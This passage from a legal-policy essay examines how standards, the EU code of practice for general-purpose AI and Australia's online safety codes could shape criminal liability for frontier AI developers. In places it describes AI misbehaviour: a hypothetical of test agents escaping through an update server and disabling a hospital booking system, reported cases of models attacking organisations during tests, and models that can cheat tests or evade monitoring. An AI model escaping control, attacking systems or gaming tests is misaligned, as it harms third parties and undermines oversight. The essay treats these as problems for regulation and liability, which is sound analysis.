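The AI Act's presumption of conformity was designed for regulators, but it may soon matter to criminal courts too. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 punishes failures to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI. EN 18286 would give a defendant there limited help, because a presumption about quality management does not establish that a particular safeguard was in place.

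British law already contains similar presumptions for ordinary products. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Article 12* presumes that a product made to a designated standard (the British equivalent of a harmonised one) meets the requirements that the standard covers. Parliament could adapt this for an AI offence like the one Slabe proposes:

*1. If the developer proves that it was following a designated standard at the time of the conduct that caused the harm, the court presumes that the developer took reasonable precautions against the risks which that standard covers.*

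*2. The presumption ends if the prosecution proves that the developer knew, or should have known, that following the standard left a serious risk of such harm.*

*3. If the presumption ends, the developer may still prove by other evidence that its precautions were reasonable.*

The trial would then have up to four stages:

1. The prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the developer's system caused the harm.
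2. The developer proves on the balance of probabilities that it followed the standard in practice, and that the standard covered the risk that led to the harm. A certificate would help, but it should not be enough by itself.
3. The prosecution tries to prove that the developer had reason to know the standard was not enough. If it fails, the court acquits.
4. If it succeeds, the developer must prove the ordinary procedures defence, as if there had been no standard.

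In a hypothetical example, a developer in 2028 tests its agents under a standard that requires it to cut the test computers off from the internet and have outsiders attack that barrier once a year. In March, another company publishes an account of agents escaping through a server that supplies software updates. In June, the developer's agents escape by the same route and disable a hospital's booking system.

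The developer shows that it followed the standard, so the court presumes its precautions were reasonable. The prosecutor then produces an email showing that the head of security read the March report and did nothing about it. The presumption ends, and the developer has to persuade the jury another way, perhaps by proving that a fix would have taken six months. If the other company had published its report only the day before the escape, the developer would probably have kept the presumption and been acquitted.

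Parliament would have to set the prosecution's standard of proof at the third stage. Prosecutors must normally prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, but requiring that here would bring the presumption close to a safe harbour, since most evidence of what a developer should have known is in the developer's own files. The balance of probabilities seems fairer. A prosecutor who met that standard would only return the burden to the developer, not win a conviction.

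To discourage capture, a developer should also lose the presumption if it helped write the standard and withheld test results showing that the text was too weak. Otherwise, a company could keep a known danger out of the standard and then rely on that standard in court.

### When the standard is out of date

The second clause of the draft covers an old standard only if the developer had reason to know about the problem, so officials also need a way to withdraw the standard. A UK government notice on machinery safety gives some designated standards a removal date, and from that date they no longer create a presumption. An AI offence could copy this. The court should apply the list as it stood at the time of the conduct, so that a developer does not become guilty because a minister later withdrew the standard.

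Parliament could go further and make every standard expire automatically. Suppose each edition lasted two years, but its replacement took 41 months, as EN 18286 did. Even if the committee started on the replacement immediately, developers would have no valid standard for 17 months out of every 41. Parliament would do better to let a minister suspend a single faulty clause within days and give the committee a fixed period to repair it. Developers would then lose certainty only about that clause. The minister would need advice from people who understand the fault, and should publish that advice.

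The Omnibus bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, and part of the ban depends on whether the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Its preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This test cannot go out of date, but as with the word "reasonable" in the British fraud offence, providers cannot look up what it requires in a published list.

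### Certainty and the weak text

A presumption would give a careful developer more than any British minister has offered so far. The developer could choose its precautions, keep records to prove it took them, and expect an acquittal if an accident nobody foresaw still happened. The standard would also reduce hindsight bias. If a careless company were acquitted because the standard was poor, its victims could still claim compensation in a civil court, whereas a wrongful conviction is much harder to put right.

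But a weak standard would do damage long before any trial. A developer that had planned to spend six weeks attacking a new model might spend two if the standard required no more. Since there are only a handful of frontier developers, they might all adopt the same weak precaution, and one new method of escape could then defeat it at every company. A vague word such as "reasonable" at least gives each company a reason to be more careful than its competitors.

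EN 18286 is too general to support a presumption in a criminal trial about a frontier model. A developer could satisfy such a standard with an orderly testing procedure that missed the danger, and the prosecution would then have to prove that the developer should have known better. Compliance should count only as evidence in the developer's favour. That evidence would still be useful to a jury. Skansen would have been in a much stronger position if it had documented its controls and recorded who was responsible for them.

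A presumption would be easier to justify for the more detailed profiles that Bisconti and Galisai suggest. A profile for testing agents could require the developer to record every tool an agent used, to have a team independent of the barrier's builders attack it, and to give agents more freedom only in stages. A jury could check compliance with each requirement from the records.

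## Standards that must be bought to be read

The EU's Official Journal publishes a harmonised standard's reference but not its text, so a company that wants to know what EN 18286 requires will usually buy a copy. If Parliament gave such a standard weight in a criminal trial, a text that is privately copyrighted and sold would help decide guilt.

### Who owns and sells the text

The experts who draft a European standard assign the right to exploit their work to CEN and CENELEC, as the European Commission explained to the Ombudsman. The national standards bodies then sell the finished text. BSI, the British body, announced the publication of EN 18286 on 24 July 2026 in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The standard has no single European price, because each national body sets its own. An online shop offers CEN's text as a PDF "after purchase", and the Slovenian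 edition of the 2025 draft forbids copying any part of it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has charged roughly 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, its standard on AI management.

Such a sum is negligible for a frontier developer, but it matters more to a small firm that builds products on another company's model, or to a victim trying to find out whether the developer did what it should have. The costs can also add up, because standards often refer to one another. A provider would probably want the other AI standards that the Commission has requested as well as EN 18286, although the draft of EN 18286 does not require readers to consult any other document.

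### A cracked building in Dublin

The legal argument for free access to standards began with a dispute over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs before suing its supplier. The Irish High Court blamed pyrite, a sulphur-containing mineral, and found that the stone did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard. Anyone who bought that standard to check the sulphur limit would have needed a second standard to learn how to measure sulphur.

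The Irish Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private organisation. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Official Journal has published its reference. The Court pointed to the Commission's control over the drafting and to the standard's role in determining which products benefit from the presumption of conformity. It reached this conclusion even though compliance could also be proved in other ways.

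The Court also held that the presumption exists only to let products circulate freely in the EU. An Irish judge hearing a contract claim therefore did not have to presume that the stone was fit for its purpose, or accept only the test method in the standard. By the same reasoning, a developer charged with a national crime separate from the AI Act could probably not rely on the Act's presumption. To give developers that protection, Parliament would have to write a presumption into the offence itself.

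### Four standards and a right to see them

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish transparency group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that support EU rules on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because of CEN's copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On appeal, the two groups argued that CEN had no copyright in the standards and that the public had an overriding interest in reading them (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

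The Court of Justice accepted the second argument on 5 March 2024 and annulled the Commission's refusal. Since harmonised standards are part of EU law, people must be able to read them to know their rights and check whether a product complies.

The Court did not decide whether a text that has become part of the law can still be under copyright. Advocate General Laila Medina, one of the Court's advisers, had doubted in 2023 that it can. The standards bodies saw the lack of a decision as something of a victory, and CEN and CENELEC titled their statement that day *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). The Court applied a law on access to documents, which helps people who request documents the Commission holds. It did not order the Commission to publish every harmonised standard in the Official Journal, and national bodies can go on selling them.

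Officials' later descriptions of the case law go further than the 2024 order, although they follow naturally from its reasoning. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), wrote of a requirement for free access to the content of harmonised standards. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing summarised by EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, that under the Court's rulings standards should be "public, free, and accessible".

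### What has changed since 2024

The Commission now lets people read harmonised standards online if they log in with an EU account. A European Commission (2025) decision shows that access could be slow in the first year. One applicant received no answer within the legal time limit, complained on 29 July 2024 and got the link on 13 November. The Commission could not disclose the full English text of one of the standards, on environmental labels, because it held only the cover and foreword in English.

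The European Commission told the Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of EU law, and so subject to the 2024 ruling, only when the Official Journal cites it. The Journal cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so the Commission should now disclose it on request. The Commission still refuses to release drafts, minutes and experts' contributions because it says this would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. That refusal could obstruct a prosecutor who suspected that a developer had helped write a weak standard and kept quiet about the weakness, because those papers might contain the evidence. A British law creating an offence should let the court order their disclosure.

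ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, went to court in December 2024 after the Commission granted access to some of their standards. They complained that the Commission had not consulted them or considered whether the public interest extended to international standards as well as harmonised ones, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's notice *Case T-631/24* (2025). MLex's *EU Commission taken to court over disclosure of international standards* (2025) reports that they also argued disclosure would "seriously undermine" their commercial interests. They have a point, since the 2024 ruling concerned harmonised standards, and publication by ISO does not in itself make a standard part of EU law. But some European standards reproduce ISO texts, so publishing those standards also means publishing ISO's work.

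On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a more general solution, a new regulation that would repeal the existing law on standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). It would guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law through dedicated repositories (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). This would cover about 3,650 of Europe's 27,000 standards, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. The European Parliament and national governments still have to approve the proposal (Eunews, *Technical standards for businesses*, 2026). In December three small-business groups were lobbying for changes to it (SBS, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

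### The American answer

American legislatures and agencies often make a private standard binding by citing it. In 2013 ASTM International and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting hundreds of these standards online. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Public.Resource.Org in September 2023 under fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission.

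The judges reasoned that Public.Resource.Org made no money from the texts and posted them to inform people about the law. It had to copy the standards in full because the law had adopted them that way. The judges also found the evidence of lost sales weak, partly because laws often cite old editions long after the standards bodies have begun to sell new ones. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, and the EU's judges left that question in much the same state six months later.

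Under the European ruling, a reader has to ask an official for the text, while the American ruling lets a non-profit publish it without asking anybody. But fair use protected only standards that had been incorporated into law, and the lower court had refused to protect the posting of 32 that had not been. It is less clear how American judges would treat a voluntary standard such as EN 18286.

Another American case has had a similar result so far. In October 2024, a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes for profit, to take down ASTM standards while ASTM's lawsuit against it continued. ASTM appealed.

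### Does criminal law require free access?

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and EU countries, forbids punishing anyone for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has added that people must be able to find out what the law forbids and foresee how it will apply. The court also applied Article 7 to companies in *G.I.E.M. v Italy* (2018).

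That court expects professionals to make some effort to learn the rules. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products reserved for pharmacies complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. He lost because he could have taken legal advice. *Groppera Radio v Switzerland* (1990) is closer to the problem of paid standards, although it concerned freedom of expression and not Article 7. A radio company objected that Switzerland had enforced technical rules against it without publishing them in full. The judges found the rules accessible enough because they were meant for specialists, who could find out where to get them. A frontier developer that said it didn't know a standard because it had to pay to read it would almost certainly lose too.

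Its case would be weakest where the standard can only help the defence. An offence like Slabe's already requires developers to take reasonable precautions, and a developer that had never opened the standard could still use other evidence to prove that it took them. The price would only make one way of winning an acquittal less convenient.

The objection is stronger when failure to follow the standard counts as evidence of guilt. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 goes further, because if an employer on trial did not follow a relevant part of an approved code of practice, the court treats the breach as proved unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lets anyone download its codes free. An AI standard with similar force would be close to a list of legal duties, and a small company could fairly object to paying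 for it, even if the human rights court would probably expect the company to pay.

If Parliament went further and made breaching the standard a crime in itself, it should not allow anyone to charge for the text. The EU's judges came close to this position in *Stichting Rookpreventie* (2022), a case about ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money* (2024) explains that they held that standards made mandatory by EU legislation bind the public only if the Official Journal has published them. But they treated tobacco manufacturers differently, because manufacturers could get the text from the standards bodies.

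Article 7 is therefore a weak argument for free access to a standard for frontier AI, because it protects defendants and these defendants can afford a copy. The better argument is that other people need to read the standard too. Jurors would see the relevant clauses, since British copyright law allows copying for court proceedings. But a family deciding whether to press for a prosecution needs the text long before a trial, and an MP who wants to know why a company was acquitted also needs it. An independent researcher who could read a test procedure for free might notice that a model can cheat it, which the committee would want to know before an accident.

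### Who would pay for the drafting

The standards bodies reply that sales pay for their work. Fortuna (2024), in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding*, reported that the 2024 judgment could threaten a lucrative business. Sales help pay for the staff who organise committees, edit drafts and run votes, but generally not for the experts, whose employers usually cover their time. Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, has asked for a "financially viable" way to make standards accessible.

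The smallest compromise is to let people read a standard on screen without downloading it. CEN and CENELEC (2025) said they embraced this "free readability" as long as copyright remained. On-screen access would be enough for a curious citizen, but inconvenient for a company that wanted to copy the requirements into its own procedures or a researcher who wanted to quote a faulty clause in public.

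A government could instead buy a licence to publish the few standards that matter in criminal trials. The British government has already sponsored a BSI code on the fire risk of external walls in blocks of flats, PAS 9980, which anyone can download. A licence leaves the copyright with the standards body, which could still sell the text abroad. But the body could demand a high price once Parliament had put its text into law, so ministers should agree the terms first.

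The third option is for the government to pay for the drafting. This suits frontier AI better than most subjects because so few companies need the text. Suppose, with invented figures, that the administrative work on a standard costs £300,000 and each copy sells for £200. The standards body would have to sell 1,500 copies to recover its costs, but ten frontier developers buying one each would contribute only £2,000. Consultants and universities would buy some too, but probably not enough. The body would then need other funding, and the developers would be the obvious source, which would give them more influence over the standard they are meant to be judged by.

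If the government funds the standards body, a minister might cut the money when the standard needs revision, or use it to press for a weaker text. A fixed grant for several years would reduce that risk. In return, the government should require the body to put every edition online, with the dates it was in force. A court hearing a case in 2031 about events in 2026 would need the edition in force in 2026, which might no longer be on sale.

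## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has a code of practice, free to read online, for the general-purpose models that frontier developers build, but it has no harmonised standard for them. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is far more specific than the British guidance on bribery, but it leaves developers to set the most important limits themselves.

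### How the code was written

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Under Article 56, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, arranges for codes of practice that explain how to meet these duties.

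The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. The title page of the safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists the nine experts responsible for it, three from each of three working groups. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, academics and civil society organisations, according to the Commission's announcement, reprinted by the trade agency Portugal Global. The experts produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the compliance website GPAI Safeguards. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Commission had expected to publish the final text in May 2025. It came out on 10 July, nine months after the experts were appointed, compared with 41 months from request to citation for EN 18286.

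The drafts give some evidence that the code was softened. The March draft had 16 commitments on safety and security and the final text has ten, partly because the experts merged commitments that overlapped. But the March draft's separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who report risks became only one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. EU law on whistleblowers still applies, but the chairs warned that its protections were limited. They asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel, which it has since done.

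After the code was published, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, assessed it and confirmed that it was an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

### Who signed

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories in August 2025, so the list has apparently shrunk.

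The safety chapter is irrelevant to most of the signatories, so their total number matters less than it seems. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Among the best-known American frontier developers, only Meta has not accepted the chapter.

### From the framework to the incident report

The full text of the chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the following main steps.

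| Step | What the code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework (its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks) | The developer completes it at least two weeks before release, shows it unredacted to the AI Office and reviews it at least once a year | The risk limits and most of the methods |
| Identify risks | A structured search, plus a list of risks that every developer must consider | Which other risks are systemic, and how many scenarios to work through |
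| Analyse risks | State-of-the-art tests, some of them open-ended, and an estimate of probability and severity | Which tests to run, and whether to give the estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate" |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | Measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, and a safety margin | Where each level begins, and how large the margin is |
| Reduce risks | Safety measures that hold up against people trying to defeat them, and security against theft of the model | Which safety measures to use, and alternatives to the listed security measures |
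| Report on the model | A report to the AI Office by the release date, and usually an update every six months for the most capable models | The argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Report serious incidents | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How to investigate, and how much detail the incident deserves |

The chapter is strongest on procedure and evidence. A model report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This makes it harder for a developer to show only favourable results. The developer must also state what would invalidate its justification for releasing the model. A prosecutor could later use that statement to show which warning signs the developer had recognised in advance.

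The developer must keep monitoring the model after release. Unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, the developer gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safety measures. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Over several years, this could produce more independent expert witnesses, whom a criminal court would struggle to find today.

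The code is most specific about incident reporting. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must also submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

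Signatories also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is a better approach than the prosecution took to Skansen's new anti-bribery policy. But developers only have to keep their incident records for five years. The United Insurance Brokers case took longer than that to reach a charge, so an AI offence would need a longer retention period.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

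Under the chapter's central rule, a developer may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Each developer defines "acceptable" in its own framework, so the rule is not the demanding benchmark it would be if the code defined the term.

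Suppose two developers have equally capable models, which can break into poorly protected computer networks but not well-protected ones. The first developer's framework counts any successful break-in as dangerous, so it must add safeguards before release. The second sets its limit at breaking into well-protected networks, so it can release its model as it is. Both limits are measurable, and both developers can write a justification. A safety margin might put the second model over the limit, but the developer also chooses the size of the margin. The AI Office could reject the second justification, but a jury would need experts to explain why it was worse than the first.

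The experts let developers set their own limits because there was no agreed figure for a tolerable chance of an AI-assisted attack, and a number chosen in 2025 might have looked absurd a year later. They also required developers to write down and defend those limits, which is more than the bribery guidance requires. Still, a developer cannot prove that its precautions were reasonable just by showing that it kept to its own limits. A criminal court should first ask whether the limits were defensible, and then whether the developer followed them.

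The code is much more concrete about who manages risk inside the company. A large developer ordinarily meets this measure if it has

- a board committee, or a similar independent body, that oversees risk;
- executives who manage the risks created by the research or products they run;
- a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, who monitors those risks and does not run research or products;
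- an audit function that checks whether the whole system is adequate.

Even these rules needed explaining, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, analyses them and adds a detailed checklist. A jury could easily check a developer's organisation against such a list, but a company with an excellent committee structure can still run a dangerous test on an insecure computer.

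### What following the code proves

Signatories to the code do not receive a presumption of compliance, which the European Commission reserves for harmonised standards. The code's statement of objectives describes it as a guide for demonstrating compliance, and adds that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". *AI Act*, by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, is therefore wrong to say that signatories should benefit from the presumption.

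A company that signs the code may rely on it to show the AI Office that it meets its duties, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers get. But the burden of proof stays with the company, so following the code counts only as evidence in its favour.

A company that does not sign the code has the same duties under the Act and must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. This applies to Meta for the whole code and to xAI for the chapters on transparency and copyright. According to UGGC Avocats, the Commission has said that it will check non-signatories more strictly. Meta might still have better safeguards than a signatory, but it would have to explain them without a shared text to refer to.

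The code also allows signatories to use alternative methods. A developer that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently can ask for its method to be recognised as an advance in the state of the art. A British court should likewise expect a developer to explain a departure from the code, but should not assume that the departure was careless.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had to meet their duties from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, it has to wait until August 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the AI Office's powers, which include demanding documents, testing models itself, ordering corrections and imposing fines. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw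 or recall a model in extreme cases. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first ones to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday. The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). One set of questions concerned copyright and training data, and the other covered security, external testing and monitoring of models after release.

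The Commission did not name the recipients at first. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported in October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations during tests. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has apparently not imposed a fine or opened a formal investigation under the Act since.

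Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. She also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing. This is a serious problem for any benchmark that relies on self-reporting, because a deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident never starts if poor monitoring keeps the developer from learning of it. A court should treat a developer's ignorance of its agents' conduct as a reason to doubt its precautions.

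The Commission's authority over these incidents is also uncertain. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still being tested. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. This reading seems odd, since a developer would have no duty to secure the test until it had already gone wrong.

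The code is broader on paper because signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development, but it requires a full risk assessment only before release and after certain changes. During development, developers may use lighter checks, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance, and must investigate further if these reveal a problem. Those checks may come too late for agents that can attack real computers during a test. A British offence should explicitly cover testing and require a proper assessment before such a test begins.

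### Keeping the code current

The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes "as appropriate" but sets no interval. When the code came out, its chairs asked for a regular review, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Commission has apparently not revised the text since July 2025.

The code's requirements can change without a new edition. It repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", so a test that was good enough in 2025 may fall short in 2027. The AI Office can also issue guidance, and signatories accept that the code must be read in line with it. A developer must review its framework before the yearly review is due if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model suggests that its own risks may be unacceptable. This rule would be valuable in a criminal trial, since a developer that had ignored another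 company's published accident would have broken a signed commitment.

A state-of-the-art requirement gives developers less certainty than an incident deadline because they cannot look up the state of the art, and two honest experts may disagree about it. Frontier developers also do much of the relevant research and may keep their best methods private, which would make it hard for a court to establish what the state of the art was on a given date.

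### Complaints about access and overreach

In spring 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued that the code's drafting process favoured industry. The Commission had invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, while other participants had fewer chances to speak. The chairs said that their text incorporated comments from providers, civil society and independent experts over several rounds, and that it had required difficult trade-offs. This statement does not address the complaint about unequal access.

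Meeting providers separately made sense because only they knew which tests they could run, but it also gave these likely defendants an unusual opportunity to influence the drafters. The code still has two advantages over EN 18286, whose drafters' employers remain largely hidden. The people who led the code's drafting put their names on it, and none of them represented a company. Capture may be a greater risk now that the text is finished, because signatories discuss how to apply it consistently in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. The AI Office should publish any interpretation the taskforce agrees on.

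Meta made the opposite complaint. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission, as quoted by Paul Weiss, says the code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Meta is partly right, because the code adds details that are not in the Act, such as the 30 business days for publishing an evaluator's findings and the five random samples. But a company may choose another method, so the overreach is fairly mild. The objection would be stronger if a criminal court treated every departure from the code as evidence of guilt, because a voluntary text would then bind companies that had refused to sign it.

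A newer criticism is that the AI Office cannot check what developers tell it. In November 2026, several civil society groups, supported by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. The chairs had given a similar warning in 2025, when they called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and much higher pay for technical experts. The Commission has since begun to build secure facilities for testing models itself. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts now supports the AI Office.

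## Australia's industry codes registered by a regulator

Independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and companies could decline to sign it. In Australia, trade associations write the safety codes for online services, and a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, decides whether they are good enough. A code that she registers binds every company in that part of the industry, including those that did not help draft it. The codes deal with illegal and age-restricted material, not with dangers like an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. But they have covered some AI products since 2023, and they show what happens when a regulator rejects an industry's draft.

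### The route to a binding text

The Online Safety Act 2021, in the version published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), divides the online industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines and app stores. The procedure is the same for each:

1. The Commissioner asks a body that represents the section to write a code on matters she specifies, and allows it at least 120 days.
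2. The body publishes a draft, gives the public and the industry at least 30 days to comment, and consults the Commissioner.
3. The Commissioner decides whether the code provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters that are important to the community.
4. If it does, she may register it. If it does not, she may write a binding industry standard instead, after at least 30 days of public consultation.

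The eSafety Commissioner may also write a standard if the industry ignores her request for a code, so companies cannot avoid regulation by refusing to draft one. However, eSafety's *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025) explains that she cannot write or amend the code itself.

A company that breaks a standard is immediately liable to a civil penalty, but one that breaks a code is liable only if it then disobeys a direction to comply. The maximum penalty was nearly A$700,000 a day in 2023, and eSafety, the Commissioner's office, now gives it as A$49.5 million. This limit is flat, whereas the EU's maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose AI rises with turnover and would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

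### The 2023 refusals

The Act came into force in January 2022, and Parliament wanted the first codes registered within six months. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, sent her requests on 11 April. She set a deadline of 9 September, which was already later than Parliament's target, and later extended it to 18 November.

None of the first drafts satisfied Inman Grant, and she published her objections in February 2023. In *Statement of Preliminary Views*, she wrote that the messaging code lacked appropriate safeguards on four matters (Inman Grant, 2023). The associations sent revised drafts on 31 March.

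On 31 May the eSafety Commissioner accepted five codes, refused two and reserved her decision on the code for search engines. One of the refused codes covered email, messaging, dating and online games. The other covered most websites and apps, as well as storage services such as iCloud and Google Drive. eSafety (2023) called the requirements missing from these two codes basic and "non-negotiable".

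eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for refusing the code on websites and storage is specific. The draft required the riskiest websites to detect known images of child sexual abuse, but did not require this of storage services. When eSafety suggested adding it, the associations replied that they could not agree because of privacy concerns and differences between services. eSafety answered that many companies, including some large storage providers, already used hash matching. This technique compares a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of images that specialist organisations have identified, so nobody has to look at the file.

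eSafety also objected that the draft excused storage services from enforcing their own rules if they considered themselves unable to review the material. It feared that companies would judge what they could do by how they had already set up their systems, and would not make changes that were feasible. An AI developer could use the same excuse if it gave its agents tools that it had no means of monitoring, and then claimed that monitoring was impossible.

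The Commissioner then wrote two standards of her own. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), she consulted on them in November and December 2023 and received 51 submissions. One standard requires storage services to detect and remove known child abuse and pro-terror material where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. It does not require any company to weaken end-to-end encryption, which partly answers the privacy objection. The standards took effect in December 2024, almost 19 months after the refusals. Until then, these services had neither a code nor a standard to follow.

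### Reworking the search code for generative AI

Microsoft and Google announced in 2023 that they would build generative AI into their search engines. The draft search code did not cover this, so the Commissioner asked the associations for a new version within about four weeks. They sent one on 6 July and, after she commented on it, another on 14 August. She registered the code on 12 September, a little over three months after reserving her decision.

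eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the search code lists what it now requires. Search engines must take appropriate steps to keep child abuse material out of AI-written answers and to reduce the risks from synthetic material. They must also make clear when a user is dealing with AI. Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), one of the associations that drafted the code, told RNZ (2023) that it was pleased with the result.

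This was quick for a legal text, but only because the Commissioner had not yet registered the code. If she had registered it on 1 March and a serious gap had appeared in April, she could not have replaced it with a standard for being deficient until 28 August, because the Act protects a new code for 180 days. She could have asked for a new code at once, but would have had to give the drafters at least 120 days. Companies need some stability, but for frontier AI a law should also let the regulator impose a temporary clause within days of an accident.

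### Companion chatbots

The next round of codes was meant to keep children away from pornography, violent material and content about suicide or self-harm. The Commissioner requested them on 1 July 2024. According to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, she told the associations in April 2025 that their drafts were not good enough, and she received new ones in May. She registered three codes on 27 June, including one for search engines.

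One of her main concerns about the other drafts was companion chatbots, AI programs that act as a friend or partner. The measures on chatbots did not cover those built into messaging services or social media. According to eSafety, she said in June that she would "move to developing mandatory standards" if the codes still fell short. The associations returned their final drafts on 4 July, and she registered the remaining six codes on 9 September.

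These six codes took effect on 9 March 2026. Providers of companion chatbots must now check users' ages, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026). They must also prevent sexually explicit conversations and conversations about self-harm with minors, according to Digital Watch's *Australia introduces strict online child safety rules covering AI chatbots*. The public can report breaches to eSafety. In April, eSafety's *Age-restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) stated that the office was monitoring how companies were implementing the codes.

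The table shows the time from each request to a binding text. Most dates for the first round come from eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*.

| Text | Requested | Registered | In force | Months from request to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
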